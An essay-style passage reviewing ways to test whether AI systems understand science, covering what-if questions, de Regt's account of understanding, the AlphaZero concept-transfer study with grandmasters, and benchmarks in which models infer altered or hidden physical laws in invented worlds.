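
### What-if questions, new cases and new concepts

What-if questions separate the three accounts more clearly than predictions do.

| Question | Epicycles | Kepler | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Mars be in two years? | Roughly right | Right | Right |
| How long would a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth take to go round? | No answer | 8 years | 8 years |
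| How long would a planet at the Earth's distance take if the Sun had four times its mass? | No answer | No answer | 6 months |
| What path would a comet from another star take past the Sun? | No answer | No answer | A hyperbola |

A system could pass by memorising answers, but only if the evaluator asks few questions. Giving each of the eight planets one of ten possible masses produces 100 million different solar systems to ask about. A simulator is harder to detect because it can calculate new answers. A program that applies Newton's law in tiny steps can answer endless questions about orbits, but it can't explain why so many of them are ellipses.

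A related test is whether a law or theory carries over to new cases. Jupiter's moon Europa is 1.59 times as far from Jupiter as its neighbour Io and takes 2.01 times as long to go round, which fits Kepler's third law. The constant in the law is different for Jupiter's moons than for the planets, though, and this was unexplained until Newton's theory showed that it is because Jupiter is lighter than the Sun. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place.

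Epicycles also carry over to new cases, in the sense that an astronomer can fit new circles to any new planet. To avoid giving credit for this, the evaluator should record how many observations the system needs in the new case. A system that needs as many as it did in the first case has carried over very little.

The last sign is the invention of useful concepts. Newton's concept of mass, for example, let astronomers weigh Jupiter by timing its moons. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes two neural networks that recovered such concepts. One learned from planetary positions as seen from the Earth, and researchers found Sun-centred coordinates inside it. The other learned from 30 years of data on planets and moons, and researchers used it with a program that searches for formulas to recover Newton's law of gravitation and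 the correct masses.

Both results are impressive, but Krenn and colleagues warn that the people who built such systems knew what they were looking for and may have steered them towards it without meaning to. The second team also assumed several symmetries and other physical laws. A system could also invent a new term that doesn't help solve anything. A fair test of a new concept is whether it makes another problem easier to solve, preferably one nobody had in mind when the system came up with the concept.

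### De Regt's account of scientific understanding

The philosopher Henk de Regt has combined several of these signs into one account. In this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific understanding across disciplines*).

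A theory is *intelligible* to scientists if it has qualities that help them use it. These qualities matter because scientists have to make decisions when they apply a theory to the world. To model the Earth's orbit, for example, someone has to decide to treat the Earth as a point and ignore the pull of Jupiter. De Regt's test is whether scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

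One such question is whether a satellite in a low circular orbit ends up moving faster or slower when thin air drags on it. Someone who understands Newton's theory well can see that it moves faster, because the drag makes it sink into a lower orbit, where satellites travel faster.

The ban on exact calculation is harder to apply to a machine. People can't calculate an orbit step by step in their heads, so a quick correct answer is a sign of insight. A computer can do the calculation in a fraction of a second, and its answer would look the same. Withholding the numbers, as in the satellite question, makes calculation harder, but a system could still make up numbers and run the simulation.

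Passing this test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and de Regt and colleagues find that other standards apply in other fields. Some astrophysicists understand a simulation by picturing how the star changes, while others want a long derivation. Mathematicians distinguish proofs that show why a theorem is true from proofs that only show that it is true. Engineers want an explanation of a failure that helps them redesign the part. Most theories in psychology are qualitative and make unclear predictions, so the test is less useful there. A new domain has no community of experts with settled standards, so the evaluator has to choose some and defend them.

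De Regt's kind of understanding requires neither a feeling of insight nor a true theory, as the podcast Brain Inspired notes in introducing an interview with him. Ptolemy's followers could see without calculation that Mars should be brightest while it moves backwards, because in their model the epicycle then brings it closest to the Earth. By De Regt's standard, they seem to have understood something about Mars, at least to the accuracy of the naked eye. A standard that required a strictly true theory would exclude Newton as well, because Einstein's theory of gravity replaced his.

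Philosophers disagree about what else understanding involves. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) argue that novel predictions, grasping and transparency are not reasonable conditions for ideal understanding. Even if they are right, an evaluator needs novel predictions as evidence of understanding, because a system that only repeats known results may have memorized them.

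### A benchmark of what, why and what-if

De Regt and three colleagues turned his account into a plan for a test in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron et al., 2024). They treat understanding as an ability rather than a state of mind. Teachers judge students' understanding by their answers, without inspecting their brains, and the four researchers apply the same standard to machines. Their proposed test has three types of question.

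*What-questions* ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. They check whether the system has the facts that an explanation would need.

*Why-questions* ask for an explanation. They may concern a single fact (why is charge conserved?), a contrast (why did patient A get better rather than patient B?) or a resemblance (why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate?). Contrasts are especially useful for guarding against memorised answers, because the evaluator can keep changing the comparison. A textbook explains why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, but perhaps not why it does so less often than Jupiter.

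*W-questions* are about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. Some involve a change to a quantity already in the model, such as the stiffness of a spring with a weight on it. Others involve something from outside the model, such as the spring breaking. For planets, an example of the first kind is a change in the Sun's mass, and an example of the second is another star passing through the solar system.

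A system's score depends on how many questions it answers correctly, with different weights for different questions. Barman and colleagues do not fix the weights, and the result can depend on them. In this invented example, two systems each answer ten questions of each type about orbits.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| What-questions right | 10 | 4 |
| Why-questions right | 5 | 5 |
| W-questions right | 2 | 7 |
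| Score with equal weights, out of 30 | 17 | 16 |
| Score with weights of 1, 2 and 3, out of 60 | 26 | 35 |

System A can recall facts from an almanac, while system B can reason about orbits. B's result is much more interesting for an unfamiliar domain, so the w-questions should count most. A reviewer of the paper suggested that w-questions alone might be enough. Barman and colleagues replied that this would hide partial progress, because a system that can explain but can't yet handle hypothetical cases would score the same as one that can't answer any questions. Publishing the three scores separately would keep this information and avoid the argument about weights.

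The plan leaves the questions to experts in each field and recommends keeping the answers off the internet. It also uses questions that nobody can answer yet. A field could publish these questions, record a system's answers, and mark them years later, once the correct answers are known. This is slow, but it is one of the few ways to test understanding that people do not already have.

### Passing the understanding to a person

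Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They argue that scientists would gladly use it but would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Similarly, finding the best battery material so far would not count as understanding unless chemists could use the principle behind it elsewhere.

They offer two conditions, either of which would show that a machine has gained scientific understanding. The first, which adds to de Regt's test, is that the machine can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that the machine "can transfer its understanding to a human expert".

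Taken alone, the second condition is too easy to meet. Even a book can meet it, since Newton's *Principia* has transferred a great deal of understanding to human experts. The full test that Krenn and colleagues propose excludes books because the teacher has to answer questions. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions both of them separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart in a variety of contexts, the teacher counts as having understood the theory.

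Barman and colleagues find three faults in this test:

- A good teacher can fail because the student is a poor learner.
- A teacher and student who are equally wrong can pass, because their explanations are equally bad.
- The result depends on the referee, since nobody has defined the contexts or how to judge the quality of an explanation.

They would instead give the student one exam before the lessons and another afterwards, with different questions on the same material. The student's improvement measures the teaching, and a separate exam for the teacher measures its own understanding. This is clearly better, but it still needs a second group of students who spend the same time studying without the machine, since people can improve just by taking the first exam and thinking about it.

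Krenn and colleagues also believe that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to explain it to people, however far it is beyond what experts know. This makes the ability to explain something a necessary condition for understanding it, not just a sufficient one. They give little argument for this, and plenty of people understand things they can't teach.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

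The best experiment on passing a machine's knowledge to people used chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

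AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers inside its neural network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in these numbers as follows:

1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something that the program learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They searched for a simple pattern in the numbers that was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, along the chosen line, and treated this pattern as a candidate concept.
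3. They found other positions with the same pattern and used them to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the right move in such positions. They kept a concept only if this student could learn it and apply it to positions it had not seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because the patterns were no easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and so might not be new to people.

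Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates remained. Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
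|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move by Black, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Even after seeing the solution, one grandmaster described another of AlphaZero's plans as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

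All four players improved, and players of this standard don't have much left to learn from ordinary puzzles. But the sample is tiny, as Schut and colleagues stress. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because that mix of rises and falls implies at least 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but not by a wide margin.

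The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues did test the machine students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and found that these taught them less. The grandmasters may just have learned that the answers to these puzzles are strange moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues accept that this is possible, though they think top players are less prone to it because they look for such moves anyway. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so a different move that was just as good would have scored nothing.

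Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, it is unclear how well they understood them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles they print for one concept have in common. The study tested whether players could apply an idea to new positions, but not whether they could explain it or say when it would fail. Similarly, someone might learn to predict the backward motion of Mars from many star charts without being able to explain it. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would add the what-if questions the study lacked.

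The researchers, not AlphaZero, found the concepts, chose the examples and designed the lessons. The study therefore shows that a machine can contain knowledge people can learn, but Krenn and colleagues require more than this before they say a machine understands.

### Language models as teachers

Language models can explain things in words, which AlphaZero can't, and several later studies have tested them as teachers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. Students who had LearnLM's help answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who had only a written hint. The advantage over human tutors could be anywhere from slightly negative to 12 percentage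 points. Testing students on the next unit was a good choice because it measures whether the help carries over, but the trial covered school material that people had long understood.

Other experiments test parts of what a teacher does. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), a model sees the route a learner took through a network of rewards and chooses one connection to reveal. Choosing well depends on working out what the learner doesn't know. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models put into words what expert tutors know but have never written down, and novice tutors use these explanations to respond to students' mistakes. The second experiment is closer to what an evaluator needs because the models explain unwritten knowledge, although the expert tutors already had it.

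*Language and Experience* (2025) comes closest. People and AI agents learned ten video games partly by playing and partly from written advice, which helped both of them avoid dangers and make key discoveries sooner. Advice also helped when it passed between people and agents. The agents' advice drew on what they had worked out for themselves about how the games behaved. However, ordinary players could have found the same things by playing a little longer.

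None of these studies combines a discovery new to experts with a machine that explains it to them. A suitable experiment would give a model's new result to two groups of experts, let only one group use the model as a tutor, and test both groups on the result's implications.

### A domain that no person can follow

A system could predict a domain extremely well while able people still couldn't follow its account after years of lessons. Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its better play. They describe the deeper representations as alien,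 but accuracy may have fallen simply because the last layers keep only what the network needs to choose a move.

Mathematics provides clearer cases. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, discuss a large set of new results that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. They call a checked result that no human grasps *verified* but not *understood*. It becomes understood when members of the scientific community can explain, defend and challenge it.

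Every criterion except explanation still works in such a domain. Experiments can check predictions, answers to what-if questions and new cases, and compression can be measured without a human judge.

Another machine could take the human student's place. Krenn and colleagues allow this in principle, and Schut and colleagues did it with an early version of AlphaZero. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, this version played some kinds of position as well as AlphaZero did after training by itself for another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds. However, the student was probably easier to teach because it had the same design as its teacher. The test would be stronger if the student had a different design, the explanation had a length limit, and the exam questions were written only after the explanation was finished, so that the teacher couldn't simply pass on the answers.

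If the evaluator instead requires that people come to understand the domain, a system could open up a new science and score zero. The score would also depend on who the students were. Few readers in 1687 could follow the *Principia*, and Newton would have failed a test that used John Locke as the student. Locke reportedly asked the physicist Christiaan Huygens whether the mathematics was sound, and took it on trust when Huygens said yes.

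Leaving people out also has a drawback. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a society that can use knowledge but not understand it can't notice when the knowledge goes wrong, or carry on if the machine is taken away. They don't reject using such results, but propose labelling them as not understood and paying people to work on explaining them. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and they still use lithium this way. The proposal is a sensible policy for science, but it concerns what people should want from a machine, not how much the machine comprehends.

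Human understanding also comes in degrees. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could read. Mathematicians argued about whether this was a proper proof, and came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. Heidari and Mohseni likewise require a community to understand a result collectively, but no single member has to grasp all of it. An evaluator could therefore divide a system's account among a dozen specialists, test each on their part, and report which parts nobody could defend.

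## Testing whether a system can work out the laws of an invented world

An evaluator can mark what-if questions about a new domain only if somebody knows the answers, and the designer of an invented domain knows them. The designer writes a simulator whose laws differ from those of the real world, keeps the laws secret and lets the system run experiments, usually up to a fixed number. The evaluator then scores the law the system proposes, its predictions for new situations, or both, and can also record how many experiments the system used.

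### One altered law, three verdicts

Suppose that two objects of mass 1 in an invented world attract each other with a force of 100/r^1.5, where r is the distance between them. In our universe the exponent would be 2. A system may measure the force five times, and it chooses these distances:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 100 | 35.4 | 19.2 | 12.5 | 8.94 |

Two of these measurements are enough to suggest an exponent of 1.5. Between distances 1 and 4, the force falls by a factor of 8, which is 4^1.5. Under an inverse-square law, it would have fallen by a factor of 16.

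A worse choice of distances could have hidden the fact that the force doesn't follow an inverse-square law. If all five distances had been between 4.8 and 5.2, the inverse-square law 223.6/r² would have matched every measurement to within about 2%, a difference that is easy to mistake for measurement error. At a distance of 1, however, that law gives more than twice the true force.

Suppose three systems propose different laws from the measurements in the table. The evaluator also asks each system for the force at a distance of 9, which is outside the tested range. The correct answer is 3.70.

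| Proposed law | Right form? | Largest error on the five measurements | Forecast at distance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/r^1.5 | Yes | 10% | 3.33 (10% too low) |
| A polynomial through all five points | No | 0% | 1,058 (286 times the true value) |
| 101/r^1.52 | No | 2% | 3.58 (3% too low) |

Only the first law passes a test of exact recovery that ignores constants. The polynomial ranks first on fit, and the third law ranks first on forecasting, though its exponent is slightly wrong.

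In an unfamiliar domain, the forecast is probably the most useful of the three scores, because it gives credit for being nearly right and exposes a curve that fits the existing measurements but doesn't predict new ones. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores forecasts for experimental conditions that the system hasn't tried. The new conditions should differ in more than one way. All five measurements above used objects of mass 1, so a law that left out mass could pass at every new distance but still fail for heavier objects.

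### What the textbook still gives away

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) has 324 tasks, made by altering known laws in 12 areas of physics, including gravitation, the bending of light and radioactive decay. The model chooses the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the result. In the simplest tasks, the result comes directly from the altered law. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system, so the model has to work it out from indirect effects.

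A model that recites the textbook law fails because the law has been altered, but knowing textbook physics still helps. The model can infer from words such as "mass" and "distance" which quantities matter, and the original formula is a good first guess at the altered one. Consistent with this, models averaged 53.9% on the speed of sound but only 18.1% on the Bose-Einstein distribution. That formula, from quantum physics, is the most obscure of the 12, though it may also be harder for other reasons.

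*PhysGym* (2025) studies this kind of help by controlling how much background information a model gets with each problem. Models generally succeed more often when they get more information. An evaluator could test a model on any invented world twice, once with the usual names and once with labels such as "q1" and "q2". The gap between the scores would roughly measure how much the names help.

### Recovering the formula

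Zheng and colleagues count a proposed law as correct if it is mathematically equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. An AI judge makes the comparison and agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. A separate score measures how closely the proposed law's predictions match the data.

GPT-5 was the best of the 11 models tested in 2025. It recovered 72.9% of the laws overall, but only 29.9% in the hardest setting, where both the formula and the surrounding system are complicated. Even the lowest level of measurement noise, 0.0001, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13–15%. As the noise increased, the model got fewer formulas exactly right, but its predictions stayed about as good, so the two scores diverged as they do in the example.

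A tool for running code helped the weaker models but slightly hurt the stronger ones. GPT-5's score fell to 69.6% when it had the tool. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used the tool to fit curves and settled too early on a formula that was good enough. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They built a harness called EpiCompass, which keeps a tree of the model's hypotheses and marks whether each observation supports or contradicts them. The model compares four candidates whenever it proposes a new hypothesis, and checks its final answer against the whole record.

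| Model | All tasks, simple harness | All tasks, EpiCompass | Hardest tasks, simple harness | Hardest tasks, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The table shows that a small model with a good harness can now roughly match GPT-5's performance from a year earlier. These results come from smaller models, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

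Yu and colleagues also classified the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made. With the simple harness, it made claims its data didn't support in 25.1% of runs. In 15.7%, it identified evidence against a hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. EpiCompass cut these rates to 19.8% and 9.5%. It had less effect on a third kind of mistake, considering too narrow a range of ideas, which fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. This third mistake may matter most in an unfamiliar domain, because tracking evidence carefully can't help with a hypothesis the model never generates.

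### Good forecasts with poor explanations

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 invented worlds whose laws are stranger than altered textbook laws. In one, the force between particles keeps reversing direction. In others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, or space itself pushes everything one way.

The model places test particles in the world, typically choosing where they start, how fast they move and when to observe them. It gets back their positions with some random error. After up to 16 rounds, it submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The model passes if the program's error is under 10% on a standardised scale and an AI judge with an expert's marking guide gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

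| Model | Prediction error | Explanation score, out of 1 | Worlds passed in one try | Worlds passed in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.1 | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.5's prediction error was about a fifth of Opus 4.7's, but its explanations were no better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5.5 tends to choose a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. The difference between the two explanation scores is within the margin of error, so the table alone doesn't establish that Opus understood more.

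The number of experiments changed the ranking. With 2, 4 or 8 rounds, GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus 4.7. With 16 rounds Opus overtook it, because GPT-5.5 had barely improved after the fourth round. An evaluator who reports results at only one budget could therefore report either model as the better one, depending on the budget. A budget can also apply to observations. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) limits how many observations a model can make of simulated orbits, and *MaD Physics* (2026) makes the model trade the quality of each observation against how much of the budget it uses.

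Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version with randomly chosen starting positions. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the positions themselves, while open-source models did about equally well either way. This comparison is worth copying because it separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at interpreting them.

Two runs in the world with the reversing force show how much the choice of observation times matters. In the first, Opus 4.7 watched the particles long enough to see their velocities swing back and forth, and it found the right law. In the second, it looked only at short times, when the force seems constant, and guessed that the force was proportional to 1/r. It then looked at even shorter times, became confident and submitted the wrong law.

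In another world, the attraction weakens with distance more slowly than an inverse-square law predicts. Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square law, but its forecasts still passed easily. The judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the world's main feature. The test particles presumably stayed at distances where the two laws nearly agree, so forecasts at greater distances might have revealed the mistake without a judge.

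Yu and colleagues also tested models on these worlds. With EpiCompass, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 36.4% of them in three tries, up from 18.2%. Those figures are probably 4 and 2 of the 11 public worlds. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest scores of the three models on the altered textbook laws, but it did by far the best here. Skill at discovering laws evidently depends a lot on the kind of law.

### When nobody mentions a hidden law

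In all these tests, the model is told to look for an unusual law, but scientists often have to notice first that something is odd. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put models in simulated rooms containing balls and boxes and told them to "Explore freely and report what you learn." One room obeys ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. The model has up to 100 turns to push, throw and hold objects, and can build instruments such as a pendulum.

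A report counts as a discovery if it identifies the whole law, including what the law applies to and when, and if the model's experiments support every claim in it. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. The same model played ARC-AGI-3's games almost perfectly, but there it was clear that the task was a game and the aim was to win.

Some of Astra's experiments were very good. In one room, red and blue balls changed colour when they collided. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was flipping to the other colour regardless of the other ball's colour. Astra tested this by colliding two red balls, which would both turn blue if they flipped and stay red if they swapped. Both stayed red, which showed that the balls were swapping colours.

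Astra also stopped early. It used 39 turns on average and did no better when allowed 500. When Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be unusual and gave it a clue about each room, it made discoveries in 28.6% of runs and used fewer turns. So part of the difficulty was knowing what to look for, but Astra still missed most of the laws even with a clue. Building instruments also seems to have helped, since discoveries fell to 4.8% when Astra couldn't build any.

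The gap between Astra and the other models is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 also found the whole law in 16.7% of its runs, but scored zero because the judge found an unsupported claim in every report. 97.6% of Astra's reports passed that check. Opus 5 explored for more than twice as many turns, so it may have made more claims that could be wrong. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same company as Astra, so it would be worth repeating the marking with other judges. The final report also couldn't include any explanation missing from the model's earlier notes, so a model that worked out the law only while writing the report got no credit.

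The ordinary room, where no laws are altered, is an easy way to test whether a model makes careful claims. Without such a room, a test can't distinguish a model that notices anomalies from one that reports them everywhere. Of the 36 reports on the ordinary room, 13 claimed an altered law that didn't exist or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary behaviour. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push, but the comparison wasn't fair because the ball was already moving before each push.

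### People and models in the same worlds

None of the scores above comes with a human score for comparison, but *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes one. Its method, WorldTest, has two phases. The player first explores a world with no score or goal, and can reset it at any time. The player then takes a test in an altered version of that world.

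AutumnBench applies this method to 43 small grid worlds, with three tests for each:

- Predicting: the player watches a partly covered sequence of events and picks what is under the cover in the last frame from six options.
- Detecting a change: one of the world's rules changes during play, and the player has to say when. Late answers earn partial credit, and answers before the change earn nothing.
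- Planning: the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The tests don't require a formula or written explanation. This is an advantage in an unfamiliar domain, because a player can succeed without being able to put its understanding into words, and no judge has to interpret an answer. The change-detection test is also hard to pass by memorising sequences, since the player has to know what the old rules would have produced.

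Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people did better on all three kinds of test. However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile among the 20 people who attempted it, not a typical person's score. If a problem is marked simply right or wrong, 5 correct answers out of 20 are enough for full marks. If all 20 people guessed on a prediction problem, the human score would be full marks about 23% of the time, while a single guesser would be right 17% of the time. Warrier and colleagues reasonably chose this measure because many paid participants make little effort, but each model got only one attempt.

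The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. About one in eight of the distinct actions people tried was a reset, and another one in eight was waiting to see what happened. For every model, resets and waiting together made up less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as in a controlled experiment, where you start again, change one thing and compare the results.

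Models also stuck to the rules they had inferred while exploring, even when they noticed that the test contradicted those rules. Yu and colleagues still found this fault in a newer model. But the size of the human lead in 2025 is a poor guide to the present, because models have since improved greatly at a similar grid game. AutumnBench needs new results before anyone uses it to compare people with current systems.

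### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A system may learn to predict a world well without learning its laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the real law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict where each planet would be next. The model had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and had not been trained on text. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, including in solar systems it had not seen.

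They then tested whether the model had acquired Newton's law:

1. They gave the model a little extra training on new tasks whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These quantities determine everything that happens next under Newton's laws. A model that had learned to represent orbits this way should give similar answers for planets in similar states. This one often didn't.
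2. They trained it to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. Its other force predictions were poor.
3. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predicted forces. Five different samples gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and distance played no part.

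As a check, they ran the same search on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law every time, so it can find the law when a model's predictions follow it. But the search always returns a formula, even for predictions that follow no simple rule, so the five strange formulas don't mean that the transformer had learned five strange laws.

The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction can come without the law behind it. There are several objections to concluding more than that.

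Little in the training data required the model to learn Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny. Without it, Kepler's laws describe the orbits almost perfectly, so learning Newton's law would not improve the model's predictions of the planets' positions. A fairer test would include moons, comets or tides, or planets heavy enough to disturb each other's orbits.

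The force on a planet was also hard to infer from the planet's recorded positions. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. This can't explain the whole failure, because a model that lacked only the planet's mass should still have predicted forces that weaken with the square of the distance.

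Another possible cause of the failure is the transformer's design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the failure is unclear and investigates which built-in assumptions would lead a transformer to Newton's law. The network that did recover the law from data on real planets and moons had Newton's laws of motion built into it.

Vafa and colleagues found a possible cause in experiments with the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves, then tested whether they could reconstruct the board. The models often produced the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board. They had apparently kept only the information needed to predict legal moves. The planet model may likewise have kept only what was needed to predict the next position.

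The result doesn't directly apply to the models in the other tests, because they can choose experiments, write down hypotheses and reject them, while the planet model could only observe. But it is a strong reason not to accept prediction alone as evidence of understanding, especially when the predictions concern the same kind of thing as the training data.

### Who found the variables?

In the example at the start, the system only had to find the formula connecting a distance and a force, because someone had already chosen those as the two things to measure. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the relevant variables are also known in advance in the tasks Zheng and colleagues built. Wiemann and colleagues make a similar criticism of PhysGym, which supplies named variables to control, and of Gravity-Bench, which involves only two bodies, so it is obvious what to look at.

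Microbiologists and astronomers had no such list. Deciding what to measure, such as the dark lines in a spectrum, was a large part of their discoveries.

Wiemann and colleagues' worlds partly test this, since a few contain hidden particles or an extra dimension. These were among the worlds that even the best models consistently failed. But the models still received positions and velocities, already labelled and separated by particle.

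A harder version of the example would replace distance and force with 40 unlabelled readings. Some would mix the positions of the two objects, and others would record irrelevant quantities such as temperature. The system would have to discover that one particular combination, the distance, mattered. The evaluator could score the system's forecasts of the readings in new experiments, whether or not it had chosen the same variables as the designer. Capable people should try the test too, to check whether scrambling the readings has made the world tedious rather than deep.

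The worlds are also small. Those in AutumnBench have at most five types of object, and those of Wiemann and colleagues usually have no more than about 35 particles. A model can solve one in about an hour of reasoning, and what it learns rarely helps with the next.

Finally, people designed most of these laws, so most are laws that people can think of. Physicists already know many of them. For example, a force that fades exponentially with distance governs one of Wiemann and colleagues' worlds, and such forces have been in textbooks for decades, so a model can succeed by trying every unusual force it has read about. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are unusual rather than truly novel.

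Yang and colleagues had an AI design new rooms based on mistakes Astra had made and corrected in earlier ones. In one, a ball drifts north unless another ball is inside a grey square or something has recently been pushed. Astra discovered none of the laws in three such rooms. This shows that a machine can produce harder worlds without human help, but the harder laws mostly combined familiar elements with more conditions. A designer that had learned from human science is also unlikely to stray far from it. Random programs would stray further, but the evaluator would again not know whether they contained anything to understand.

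## Testing comprehension on real science: microbiology and astronomy

Nobody designed the laws of biology or astronomy, so working one of them out would be more impressive than working out the rules of an invented world. But human writing covers most of what people know about microbes and stars, so a model trained on it may answer questions about them by recall alone.

Such questions are also getting too easy. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which physicists checked 250 model answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests. Only 12 contained real physics mistakes. Leading models had scored as low as 30%, but scores rose to as high as 94% after the physicists fixed the flawed questions.

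One remedy is to disguise the science. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's terms, then ask models to rediscover the solution. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an idea of how much disguise matters. A fairly small open model saw two rival accounts of the same evidence and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

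| Case | Original names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or dust between the stars | 67% | 42% |
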